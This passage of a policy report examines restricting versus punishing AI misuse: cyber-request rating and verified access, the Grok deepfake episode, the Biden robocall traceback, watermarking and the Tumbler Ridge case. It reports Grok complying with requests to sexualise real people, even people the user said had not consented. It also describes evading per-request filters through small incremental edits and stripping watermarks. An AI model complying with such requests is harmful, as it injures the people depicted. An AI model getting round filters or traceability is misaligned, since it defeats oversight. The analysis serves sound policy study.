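- *How much expertise does the answer contain?* A simple answer adds little to what the user could find with a search engine.
- *How much would the answer help a defender?* Closing off a whole class of attacks is worth more than fixing one narrow weakness.
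- *How often do legitimate users ask for this?* Refusing a common request inconveniences more people, and a very rare request is a weak sign of bad intent.

The first three answers estimate how much the response would help an attacker, and the last two show how much a refusal would hurt defenders. A company can then set its own threshold. The strictest rule in the paper allows a request only if the potential harm is low and the benefit to defenders is at least moderate.

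The extra detail separates requests that a standard catalogue of hacking techniques puts in the same category. For example, one user asks how to make a program start automatically on a Windows computer, and another asks how to do it on a Cisco network device. The experts rated the Windows request as less risky, because administrators often need to do this and antivirus software would probably notice abuse. Legitimate users make the Cisco request less often, the task takes more expertise, and abuse is harder to detect on the device.

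Judging requests by their content removes the incentive to lie about their purpose, but a security tester with a client's written permission gets the same refusal as a criminal who asks for the same thing. The ratings also depend on judgement, and the experts sometimes disagreed about how much skill a task required. Linder and colleagues have not yet built a system that assigns the ratings automatically.

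Their method would not have been enough to stop GTG-1002 either, as they acknowledge, because it examines one request at a time. Anthropic's own cases show the same weakness. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian hacker, but its safeguards were less consistent when the purpose was harder to see. A provider therefore also needs to look for patterns across an account's history, which requires keeping logs.

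### Verified access for defenders

Another response is to find out who is asking. Linder and colleagues suggest several levels of access, from basic registration to the full identity checks banks use, with more permissive answers for users who pass stricter checks. The thresholds for their five questions could then vary by user.

Anthropic already does something similar for its most capable models. Guru and colleagues write that the company tries to block prohibited work, such as developing ransomware or stealing data in bulk, as soon as someone asks for it. Riskier work that both attackers and defenders do goes through its Cyber Verification Program, which lets professional defenders keep using the models for that work. OpenAI started a comparable scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026.

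Answering only verified users can work better than refusing everyone. Suppose 1,000 people make the same request, of whom 990 are defenders and 10 are attackers. Refusing everyone stops all the attackers and all the defenders, which gives a Targetedness Ratio of 1 in Anderljung and Hazell's formula. If the provider instead answers only verified users, and 900 defenders and one attacker pass the check, it stops 90% of the attackers and about 9% of the defenders, so the ratio rises to almost 10. The ratio depends heavily on how many attackers pass.

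Verified access combines restriction with accountability because users get a capability in exchange for being traceable. In the simple model, unverified users face a higher C, since they must find another tool. Verified users keep a low C but face a higher p, because the provider knows who they are. S is probably higher for them too, since a security professional could lose their career as well as their account. Logs are also more useful to investigators when they lead to a real person rather than an invented name.

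There is more evidence that such schemes are useful than that they are safe. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview, and they found the more than 10,000 flaws mentioned earlier. Anthropic later announced that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries. None of the hacking cases in its September 2026 report involved Mythos or Fable, its most capable models. That is encouraging, but these models also have stronger filters, and the company chose which cases to include. Guru and colleagues don't say how many people have applied to the verification programme, how many Anthropic has rejected, or whether anyone has abused the access.

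Criminals are already trying to gain access to restricted models. Anthropic has seen groups try through AI vendors, outside evaluators and trusted access programmes. One Russian-speaking criminal stole keys from an AI vendor, attacked about thirty other AI companies in roughly four days, and tried more than a dozen routes to an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed. If such an attempt succeeded, the thief's activity would be logged under the name of the account's verified owner.

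A user's purpose is also hard to verify. One attacker claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies that the attacker had also broken into and extorted. One of the Hunan students had interned at a security company. Both could have offered evidence of legitimate security work, so a provider that checks credentials still needs to monitor what verified users do.

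## Sexual deepfakes: blocking the tools and punishing the users

Making a sexual deepfake can take as little as a photograph and one sentence of instructions, whereas breaking into a company's network or running a propaganda campaign takes skill, money or patience. The maker also often knows the victim. Companies and governments have tried both restriction and accountability on a large scale, so sexual deepfakes are a good test of whether small obstacles stop casual offenders.

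### Grok's image editor

People can use Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, in its own app or by tagging it in a public reply on Musk's social network X. On 29 December 2025, X introduced a feature that altered real photographs, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Users told Grok to undress people, put them in bikinis or place them in sexual poses.

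Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, explain why this differed from earlier tools. Someone who wanted such a picture used to have to find a program, get a photograph of the target, generate the image in private and post it somewhere. On X, one public reply did all of this, often using a photograph already on the site. In the simple model of the offender's choice, this reduced C almost to zero.

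Three groups estimated how much of this material Grok produced. The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, and that at least 41% of them, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok made between 29 December and 9 January. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that CCDH, with the help of AI, classed 12,995 of the sample as sexualised, which scales up to about 3 million of the full set. The research group AI Forensics looked at 50,000 tweets that mentioned Grok around the New Year, and Computer Weekly reports that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire".

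CCDH also estimated that about 23,000 of the images sexualised children. That figure must rest on only about 100 sampled images, so chance alone could put the true number anywhere from roughly 18,000 to 28,000. Consent is a bigger uncertainty, because a sexualised image doesn't necessarily show a real person, or one who objected, so 3 million is not a count of victims or offences. But if even a tenth of the images showed a real person who had not agreed, Grok made about 300,000 of them in less than two weeks.

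### Did the restrictions hold?

On 9 January, X limited the feature to paying users. This made it slightly harder to get and tied each user to a payment, but did not change what a paying user could make. On 14 January, X added technical restrictions on undressing people. The separate Grok app reportedly continued to do so, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, so a user whom X refused could switch to another product from the same company.

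Fontana and colleagues measured how often Grok still produced sexualised pictures of real people on X. Between 19 February and 27 March 2026 they collected about 2 million public conversations with Grok, sampled at random times of day, and found 50,041 with a generated image they could retrieve. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these as cases where a user had asked for a sexualised picture of a real person and Grok had complied. A human reviewer confirmed 1,526 of them, or 3.05% of the 50,041. In 57 of the confirmed cases the user claimed to be the person in the picture, and excluding those lowers the share to 2.94%.

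This 3% is not directly comparable with CCDH's 65%, because CCDH counted any sexualised image while Fontana and colleagues counted only explicit requests about real people. Fontana and colleagues also could not retrieve the images from another 1,436 conversations, and X may have deleted some of those images because they were abusive. But even if all of them had been abusive, the share would still have been under 6%. The fall was probably large, but the restrictions may not explain all of it, since some people may have lost interest after the first weeks or moved to the app, where researchers could not see them.

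The remaining abuse persisted throughout the five weeks, with one day slightly above 6%. Many users did not ask for nudity outright but changed a picture in small steps, each of which could look innocent on its own. A filter that judges one request at a time will miss much of this. Reuters also found that Grok would sexualise people even when the user said the people pictured had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). A filter does not have to infer anything from such a request, so the failure has more to do with how xAI set up its safeguards than with the limits of the technology.

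Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, argues that the company hardly tried. According to internal documents, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while the chatbot had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year. EU law requires X to assess the risks of its service every year, but Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports mentioned Grok as a risk, and one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

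Regulators have been slower than the company. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January 2026 and announced in February that it would test Grok from its own accounts, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that nine months later it had narrowed the case to illegal content and had not yet issued a provisional finding. Ofcom can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue and, in the most serious cases, ask a court to make internet providers block the site. The European Commission opened its own case in early 2026 and had not decided it by December. X changed the feature within about two weeks, well before any regulator had imposed a penalty, so it was probably responding mainly to public outrage and the prospect of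 fines.

### Punishing the people who make and share them

The US Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of someone, real or synthetic, without their consent. According to IAPP's *Take It Down Act*, the criminal part took effect immediately and added to deepfake laws in almost every state. Because the offence is publishing, it does not cover a person who makes a fake and keeps it private. The chatbot Grok posted the pictures that users had asked for from its own account, so a defendant could argue about who published them. In England and Wales, Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 goes further and covers making such an image of an adult or asking someone else to make it.

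The American law also requires platforms to remove an image and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026). The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, has enforced this requirement since 19 May 2026. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) reports that each violation can cost a platform $53,088. The FTC began by sending warning letters to 12 websites that undress people in photographs, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026).

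A 2024 audit of X, cited by Fontana and colleagues, gives some reason to expect this duty to work on large platforms. In three weeks, X removed none of the sexual images that researchers reported as non-consensual, but it quickly removed the images they reported for breach of copyright. X was evidently able to remove images quickly, and copyright law had given it a reason to do so.

Individual users have much less to fear, although courts can impose long sentences in the worst cases. In October 2024 a court in Bolton, England, jailed a man for 18 years for offences that included using AI software to turn ordinary photographs of real children into abuse images. He had also encouraged other people to rape children, so his sentence is a poor guide to the risk faced by someone who fakes a nude of a colleague.

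That risk depends mostly on how many people make such images. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* reports that ten leading undressing sites received more than 10 million visits in October 2025. Nobody knows how many people visited, but if each did so ten times that month, there were about a million users. A thousand convictions a year would then catch one user in a thousand. At those odds, harsher sentences would make little difference. Prosecutors would have to bring tens of thousands of cases a year before the average user had much reason to worry.

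Cases differ widely from the average, however, because a victim who recognises the original photograph may be able to work out who had it. Police could raise the perceived risk in schools and workplaces with fairly few cases if people there heard about them.

### The closure of MrDeepfakes

MrDeepfakes, the best-known website for sexual deepfakes, opened a week after Reddit banned its deepfakes forum, and many of the forum's members moved there. By November 2023 it held 43,000 videos of 3,800 people, with more than 1.5 billion views, according to NHPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025). It closed in early May 2025 after a company it depended on withdrew its service. The House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act a week earlier, though nobody has confirmed that this was the reason.

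Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied what happened next on three other sites: the anonymous forum 4chan and two they do not name. For each deepfake section, they combined other pornographic sections of the same site into a comparison group that had followed the same trend before the vote. They estimated the effect as the gap between the deepfake section and this group after the vote. They then repeated the calculation for each of the other sections to check whether gaps of that size also appeared where no effect was expected.

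| Section | Measure | Average weekly gap | Rank among sections tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site A, deepfakes | Posts | +737 | 1st of 27 |
| Site A, deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | 1st of 27 |
| Site B, AI-generated | Posts | +103 | 1st of 51 |
| Site B, AI-generated | Newly active contributors | +11 | 1st of 56 |
| Site B, fakes | Posts | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
| Site B, celebrities | Posts | −65 | 8th of 48 |
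| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |

Activity rose in the sections most closely connected with AI. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts on 4chan, 86% were requests for deepfakes, and posters often described the targets as girlfriends, wives, co-workers or classmates.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the law and the closure mainly moved the activity elsewhere. There is good evidence that neither reduced it on these sites, but weaker evidence that they moved it. On Site A the rise began in mid-March, six weeks before the vote. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest that users may have anticipated the law or reacted to a British deadline for platforms that month. A simpler possibility is that AI tools were improving, which would increase posting in the deepfake sections without affecting the other kinds of pornography in the comparison.

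Some MrDeepfakes contributors surely moved to other sites, but the size of the increase also suggests that displacement was not the main cause. MrDeepfakes had 48,734 posts containing media, an average of about 130 a week over its seven years. Even if it was several times busier near the end, its contributors could hardly account for 737 extra posts a week on Site A, plus the increases elsewhere, unless they began posting far more than before.

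The study ended in September 2025, eight months before platforms had to remove images within 48 hours, so it tests the new criminal offence but not the removal duty. It also counts only people who post, not those who watch. MrDeepfakes had been easy to find, so its closure may have reduced the audience even if production continued. The seizures of booter websites had similarly mixed results.

### Cutting off nudification apps

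Most people who want a fake nude can make one without a forum, using nudification apps and websites that undress the person in any photograph a user uploads. These tools have almost no legitimate use, so a blunt ban would do very little harm to other people, as Anderljung and Hazell argued.

Until recently, other companies were making these tools easier to find. Indicator counted more than 25,000 adverts for them on Meta's platforms in 2025, and Apple's and Google's app stores also carried the tools. Six of the ten leading sites let users log in with a Google account. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technologies behind these images, reports that the app stores removed dozens of the apps after press coverage. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 such sites in August 2024, and the US criminal ban began during the six months to October 2025. Visits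 to the ten leading sites still rose by 4% over those six months.

Blocking payments has had mixed results. Bellingcat's *Behind a Secretive Global Network of Non-Consensual Deepfake Pornography* (2024) found that Clothoff, one of the most popular sites, collected money through a video game marketplace by disguising its sales as games. The marketplace suspended the sellers when it found out. Civitai, a site for sharing image models that people had used for deepfakes, turned to cryptocurrency when it lost card payments. Losing card payments may still have put off some customers, as happened when PayPal cut off the booters. But payment blocks can't affect the many forums that offer deepfakes for free.

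The EU has gone furthest. Since 2 December 2026, its AI Act has banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers tools built for this purpose and general tools that companies sell without reasonable measures to prevent such content, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). Those measures could include detecting abuse or designing prompts safely, according to Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026). A company that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, Euronews (2026) reports.

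The part about general tools matters most for Grok. About 97% of the image conversations that Fontana and colleagues examined did not involve this kind of abuse, so a complete ban on image editing would stop far more legitimate use than misuse. Requiring reasonable safeguards lets the legitimate use continue, though courts will have to decide what "reasonable" means for a tool that users can steer in small steps.

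One day after the ban began, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still available in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). It is too soon to call the ban a failure, but this shows that operators did not close in advance out of fear. Benton (2026) reports in *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* that the Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such apps off their platforms. Working through the platforms may be more useful than pursuing operators who hide abroad, just as closing the booter section of HackForums did more than seizing one large booter.

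Such pressure does not affect a tool that already runs on someone's own computer. SWGfL's *Mr. Deepfake Is Down, But the Threat of Synthetic Sexual Media Remains* describes an Oxford study that found 35,000 downloadable models for making synthetic sexual images, downloaded nearly 15 million times in total. One person can account for many downloads, and some downloaders may never have used the models on a real person. The figure still suggests that many people will put up with some technical difficulty to use these models.

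### Casual and persistent users

The Grok episode offers the best support for the claim that small obstacles stop casual offenders. Undressing sites were already available to anyone in December 2025, yet when X let users do the same thing by replying to a post, Grok produced millions of sexualised images. Many of the people who requested them would presumably not have looked for a dedicated website. After X made the requests harder, abuse made up a small share of those that remained.

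The 1,526 cases that Fontana and colleagues confirmed came from 839 accounts. Most accounts appeared only once, but 170 repeat users were responsible for 56% of the cases, and the nine most active for 20%, or about 34 cases each. The true concentration may be even higher, because the researchers saw only a sample of conversations, and some people who appeared once had probably done it before.

X could have held the heaviest users accountable by banning them. Closing those nine accounts at the start would have prevented a fifth of the abuse in the sample, provided the users did not come back under other names. X would not have needed the police or a secret detection method, because the requests were public and three researchers found them from outside with an AI model that anyone can download. Bans would have done less about the hundreds of people who appeared only once, since many of them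 would have finished before X noticed. Only better filters could have stopped their requests.

### What punishment cannot repair

Prevention matters more for sexual deepfakes than for many other crimes, because the harm can't be reversed the way a stolen payment can be refunded. Even if a court convicts the maker of a deepfake, the victim's colleagues have still seen it. Fontana and colleagues cite interviews with 75 people about the abuse of real and fake intimate images, which showed that the harms went beyond immediate distress to isolation and a breakdown of victims' social lives.

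Quick removal limits the audience, but the 48 hours begin only when the victim has found the picture and sent a valid request. At the rate CCDH estimated for early January, Grok would have made about 550,000 more sexualised images in 48 hours. The duty also covers only known identical copies, so if someone alters the picture slightly, the victim may have to start again. Posts on 4chan usually disappear within days, often before a request could take effect, but anyone who has saved the image can post it elsewhere. Site A has no removal procedure, and Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro traced its infrastructure to Belize.

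Punishment can still stop the same person from making more deepfakes, it shows the people around the victim that she was wronged, and a court may award her compensation. Some victims will value these benefits a great deal. But they all depend on someone identifying the maker and come after the injury, while a working filter prevents the image from being made.

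## The fake Biden robocall and the tracing of AI output

A court can punish the maker of a deepfake only if somebody works out who made it. The best-documented test of such tracing began on Sunday 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, when thousands of likely Democratic voters got a call in what sounded like President Joe Biden's voice. It told them to "save your vote for the November election", although voting in a primary does not stop anyone from voting in November. Investigators identified the man behind the calls within 17 days. He has not gone to prison, and he says he won't pay his $6 million fine.

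The *Forfeiture Order* (2024) from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone companies, describes how little it took to make the calls. On Friday, Steve Kramer, a political consultant, approached a calling company, Voice Broadcasting. At 8:57 on Saturday morning, he emailed a script to an acquaintance, a street magician. The magician made two recordings on the website of ElevenLabs, a company that sells synthetic voices, and sent them back at 10:13. Kramer's father paid the magician $150. Voice Broadcasting had made 9,581 calls by 7:12 on Sunday evening.

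The calls displayed a false number, a practice known as spoofing. The number belonged to Kathy Sullivan, a former state party chair who was helping to run a campaign for Biden (Fortune, 2024). Kramer later told the magician that nobody could trace a spoofed call.

### Following the calls back

Kramer was wrong because a false number changes only what the recipient sees. A call usually passes through several phone companies, and each knows which company or customer handed it the call. The Industry Traceback Group, a consortium of phone companies, starts with the company whose customer received the call and asks each company in turn who passed it on, until it reaches the origin or a dead end. According to the FCC's *Report to Congress on Robocalls* (2025), investigators once needed a subpoena for every step. Since 8 January 2024, 13 days before the Biden calls, companies have had to answer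 within 24 hours.

This chain led from Lingo Telecom, which put many of the calls onto the public network, to a company called Life, then to Voice Broadcasting and finally to Kramer.

Pindrop, a company that detects synthetic speech, concluded that ElevenLabs' software had produced the voice. On 26 January, Bloomberg reported that ElevenLabs had suspended the account responsible. The public did not learn whose account it was until the magician told NBC News four weeks later.

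| Date in 2024 | Days after the calls | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 22 January | 1 | Sullivan complains and the state announces an investigation |
| 26 January | 5 | Bloomberg reports the suspension of the ElevenLabs account |
| 31 January | 10 | The traceback group's reply to a subpoena points to Lingo and Life |
| 6 February | 16 | The state announces that it has found the source of the calls |
| 7 February | 17 | Life's reply to a subpoena names Kramer as the client |
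| 23 February | 33 | The magician comes forward |
| 26 February | 36 | Kramer admits responsibility |
| 23 May | 123 | The state announces criminal charges and the FCC proposes a fine |

Investigators therefore found Kramer through the phone network, without needing to trace the AI output. Tracing the voice would have led them first to the magician, who by Kramer's account did not know how Kramer would use the recording. Emails and payments between the two men helped show what Kramer had ordered.

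Tracing the calls also led quickly to a restriction. On 6 February the FCC told other phone companies that they could block all of Lingo's traffic if it didn't deal with illegal calls within 48 hours. WSHU (2024) reports that Lingo had already suspended service to Life after learning of the investigation.

The case was easier than many because all the companies were American and Kramer had left emails with instructions. The traceback group also deals with foreign companies and with small internet phone companies that are cheap to set up. Of the 714 providers it identified in 2024, 275 were new to it. In 69% of the tracebacks it completed that year, the company where the call originated warned the caller or cut them off, down from 84% in 2023.

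### A signature that nobody had checked

American phone networks also use a system called STIR/SHAKEN to mark calls as genuine. The company that puts a call onto the network attaches a signed rating of how much it knows about the caller. An "A" means the company knows the customer and has verified the customer's link to the displayed number. A "B" means it knows the customer but has not verified that link, and a "C" means it does not know the customer and has not verified the link. The company that delivers the call can check that nobody has altered the rating, then use it to help decide whether to block the call.

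Lingo gave an A rating to all 3,978 of the fake Biden calls that it initially admitted carrying. The FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024) traces these ratings to a one-page form from July 2021, in which Life had ticked a box promising to verify its own customers' numbers. Lingo had checked nothing itself. The false ratings made other companies less likely to block the calls or warn the people who received them.

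The cryptography worked as designed and proved that Lingo had signed the calls, but it could not prove that the information Lingo signed was correct. Signed labels on AI-generated pictures and recordings have the same limit.

### What the sanctions came to

The FCC fined Kramer $1,000 for each of 3,000 calls it had verified, then doubled the total because his conduct was so serious. He neither contested nor paid the fine, and in December 2024 the FCC referred it to the Justice Department.

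The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains why Kramer could ignore the fine. In June 2026 the Supreme Court confirmed that nobody has to pay such a fine until the Justice Department has sued and won a new jury trial. The department has five years from the date of the order to sue, so in Kramer's case it has until September 2029. No interest builds up in the meantime.

Many other offenders have not paid either. The government collected no penalties in 2024 under the section of the law on illegal robocalls and spoofing. The FCC lists ten cases, including Kramer's, that it has referred to the Justice Department since 2018. According to an older Wall Street Journal count, cited in In Compliance Magazine's *Report Says Most Robocall-Related Fines Are Not Being Paid*, the government had collected about 8% of $1.5 billion in penalties since 2004.

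New Hampshire charged Kramer with 11 counts of voter suppression, each carrying up to seven years in prison, and 11 of impersonating a candidate. A jury acquitted him on all counts in June 2025, as Ramer (2025) reports in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*. He had admitted organising the calls, so his identity was never in doubt. His lawyers argued that the voter suppression law did not apply because the national party had not approved the primary, and that Biden was not a declared candidate in it. Kramer testified that he had wanted to warn people about AI.

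The civil case succeeded mainly because Kramer never appeared in court. When a defendant does not respond, an American court can treat the factual claims against them as true. The League of Women Voters had sued him under federal and state law, along with three voters who had recognised the call as fake and voted anyway. The *Report and Recommendation* (2025) of the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire proposed $7,500 for each voter and an order against similar calls in future. McAuliffe's *Order* (2025) approved this in November, 22 months after the calls. Kramer's acquittal did not prevent this outcome because the civil claims rested on different laws and needed less proof.

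Lingo settled with the FCC for $1 million, half the fine first proposed, and agreed to check its customers more thoroughly. This is the only fine in the case that anyone has agreed to pay, and Kramer told the Associated Press after his acquittal that he would not pay his. He also owes the voters $22,500 in total, which they may struggle to collect because he tried hard to avoid being served with their lawsuit.

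### What a would-be imitator could learn

In 2024 Sullivan hoped the authorities' swift action would deter others. Someone who followed the whole case would get a mixed message. The police and regulators can find you within weeks, and you may spend a year facing possibly decades in prison. But a jury may acquit you, and you may be able to ignore a $6 million fine for years.

The certainty of punishment depends on a series of steps, and in this case only the later ones failed. Better tracing of AI output would not have helped, but a clearer election law might have. It would also have helped if the FCC could collect a fine without waiting for another department to sue.

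The case still gives some support to the view that the risk of getting caught matters most. Kramer thought the calls were untraceable, texted the magician "shhhhhhh" when the news broke, and stayed silent for five weeks, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that he had wanted to raise the alarm. If he had known how tracebacks work, he might not have gone ahead. But if he did want new rules, regulators responded quickly. On 8 February, the FCC confirmed that existing limits on artificial voices in phone calls cover AI voices. For an offender who wants to raise the alarm, publicity is part of the reward, and prosecution brings more of it.

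Phone companies have more to lose than an individual caller, because other companies can refuse their traffic. Even so, the settlement may not have changed Lingo's behaviour much. In April 2025, a task force of state attorneys general wrote that Lingo still appeared to be carrying suspicious robocalls (State AG Task Force, 2025). The traceback group had sent Lingo at least 630 notices since 2019. A notice does not prove an offence, but so many notices suggest that tracing alone does little to deter.

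Nobody has measured whether fake political calls became rarer after the case.

### Three links from an output to a person

Kramer's calls left a trail through the phone companies. A picture on an anonymous forum may have no such trail, so investigators might have to start from the picture itself. They then need three links:

| Link | What can supply it | In the New Hampshire case |
|---|---|---|
| Output to model | A watermark, signed metadata or analysis of the file | Pindrop matched the voice to ElevenLabs |
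| Model to account | The provider's logs or its stored copies of outputs | ElevenLabs reportedly suspended an account |
| Account to person | Payment details, phone numbers, internet addresses or identity checks | The magician identified himself |

*Provenance metadata* is a signed record attached to a file. The main standard, Content Credentials, can record which tool made a picture, when it was made, and how it was later edited. Anyone can read the record, and a valid signature shows that it has not changed since the tool's maker signed it. But the record is separate from the picture, so a screenshot does not copy it. It also would not have reached Kramer's targets, because a phone call transmits sound, not the original file.

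A *watermark* is a pattern hidden in the output itself, such as in the pixels, the sound or the choice of words. It can survive a screenshot, but finding it requires the right detector.

*Provider records* supply the second link. A company can log each request, or it can use output matching, which means keeping a digital fingerprint of everything its model produces and comparing suspicious files with that collection. Output matching needs no visible mark, but each company can search only its own collection, and heavy editing can make a match fail.

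The third link can come only from the account's details, which may be false. A stolen key leads to the customer who lost it, as in the hacking cases. The log also identifies the person who typed the request, and that person may have been working for someone else, as the magician was.

For a downloaded model, the second and third links don't exist, and the user can often switch off the watermark as well.

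### A text watermark, worked through

Watermarking text sounds impossible, since there are no pixels to adjust. A well-known method, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, uses the fact that a language model can often continue a sentence in several ways. Before each word, the software uses a secret key and the previous word to put half of the vocabulary on a list. It then makes the model slightly more likely to choose a word from that list. The list changes at every step, so readers notice nothing. (Real systems work with tokens, which may be parts of words.)

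Someone with the key can reconstruct the lists and count how many of the words are on them. Text written without the key should hit the list about half the time. Suppose a passage of 200 words has 130 hits. The expected number is 100, and the standard deviation, which measures how much the count normally varies by chance, is the square root of 200 × 0.5 × 0.5, or √50. The test result is:

z = (130 − 100) ÷ √50 ≈ 4.2

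The count is 4.2 standard deviations above what chance predicts. Fewer than one unmarked passage in 50,000 would score this high. That is strong evidence that a single passage is marked, but a school system that tested a million human-written essays would still wrongly flag about a dozen.

The result identifies a model, or more exactly a key, but not a person. If ten million people use the same chatbot, they all get text marked with the same key, so a score of 4.2 doesn't show which of them generated the text.

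A provider could give each account its own key instead. With a million accounts, it would have to test the passage against a million keys, and about a dozen would score 4.2 or more by chance. To expect only one false match in a thousand searches, it would need a score of about 6, which takes 400 words instead of 200 at the same rate of hits. The provider could therefore tie a long text to an account, but not a social media post.

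Editing weakens the signal. If someone rewrites half of the 200 words in one block, only about half of the new words will be on the list. The expected count falls to 115 and z falls to 2.1, a score that about one in 50 unmarked passages would reach. Scattered edits weaken the signal more, because each new word also changes the list for the word after it.

### How well marks last

This matches what Google reports about its own watermark, SynthID. Google says the image version survives cropping, filters and compression, but that thoroughly rewriting or translating text can greatly reduce the detector's confidence that it carries the watermark. The text version also works less well on factual answers, where the model has fewer words to choose from.

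Watermarks are less reliable when people try to remove them. Shamshad and colleagues (2025), who won a competition to strip invisible watermarks from images, removed 95.7% of them with little loss of quality. They are specialists, and most people who share fakes will not go to that trouble. But people planning crimes have the most reason to try, so watermarks are probably better at labelling ordinary AI content than at catching criminals.

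Platforms lose or ignore many marks that nobody has tried to remove. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with Content Credentials to eight social media platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and only in the video's description. In a larger audit the same year, Indicator found that Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube correctly labelled only about 30% of its AI-generated test posts. Both tests measured what viewers could see. A platform might keep a mark without displaying it, so the tests don't measure how many marks the police could still recover.

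Combining tracing methods helps. In February 2026, after modelling 60 combinations, Microsoft researchers recommended linking signed metadata to a watermark, which can be used to find a stored copy if the metadata is lost.

### What the law now requires

The EU's AI Act requires companies to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video so that software can recognise it. The requirement took effect in August 2026, with a short grace period for systems already on the market. Marks must be robust and reliable as far as technically feasible, which leaves a lot of room for argument. People who publish deepfakes must also disclose that they are artificial, though the rules are looser for art and satire.

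California's AI Transparency Act has applied since the same month to companies whose generators have more than a million monthly users. It covers images, audio and video but not text. Each file must carry a hidden mark with the company's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier, and the company must offer the public a free tool to detect it. From January 2027, large platforms must also show users this kind of information and may not knowingly remove it.

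Both laws mainly help trace an output to the model that produced it. California's identifier could also help trace the output to an account if the company records which account received that identifier. Neither law would have made Kramer much easier to find or convict, and people who ignore election law will presumably also ignore a duty to label their deepfakes.

### The privacy objection

Legislators could go further and require every output to be traceable to a user. This would make misuse easier to punish, but it would also end anonymity for people who have done nothing wrong. A whistleblower might draft a complaint with a chatbot, and a dissident might use an image generator to mock a president. If each output carried an account number, the whistleblower's employer or the dissident's government would need only one company's records to identify them.

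Companies can also lose control of such records or have to use them for another purpose. In May 2025 an American court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, because The New York Times wanted evidence for a copyright case. The order covered users who were not involved in the case and lasted until September.

California's law partly addresses the objection. The public detection tool may show which system made a picture, but not personal information about who used the system. This protects users from other members of the public, but not from a court order or a data breach.

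Each phone company that carried the fake Biden calls knew only its own customer, so investigators had to ask the companies one by one, with subpoenas where necessary. AI providers could adopt a similar system as a compromise, with a public mark that identifies the model and private records that they release only for a specific case. The FCC sent Lingo a subpoena on 13 March, 52 days after the calls. A provider that deleted its logs after 90 days could still have answered a subpoena that late, but it could not help a woman who discovers a fake of herself a year after somebody made it.

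## The Tumbler Ridge shooting: a flagged account and no call to police

In June 2025 OpenAI had to decide whether to tell the police about a ChatGPT account that had been writing about gun violence. Unlike the investigators of the fake Biden calls, who had to find the person behind a known offence, OpenAI had identified the account before any attack happened. It closed the account but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026 the account's owner, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, shot dead eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia, and then killed herself.

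She killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that about 25 people were injured.

### What OpenAI admits and what the lawsuits allege

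In a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that an automated system had detected the account and that people had then reviewed it for rule violations and a possible referral to the police. According to the letter, OpenAI banned the account but did not report the user because it did not find "credible and imminent planning", which it then required for a referral.

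After the police released the shooter's name, OpenAI discovered her second account and reported it to them. The company's system for spotting banned users who return had missed her. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police to the banned account.

The plaintiffs suing OpenAI claim that two employees who reviewed the account thought Van Rootselaar posed a credible threat of serious physical harm and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). British Columbia's government alleges that the review team wanted to tell the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and that OpenAI's leaders refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). No court has tested either claim.

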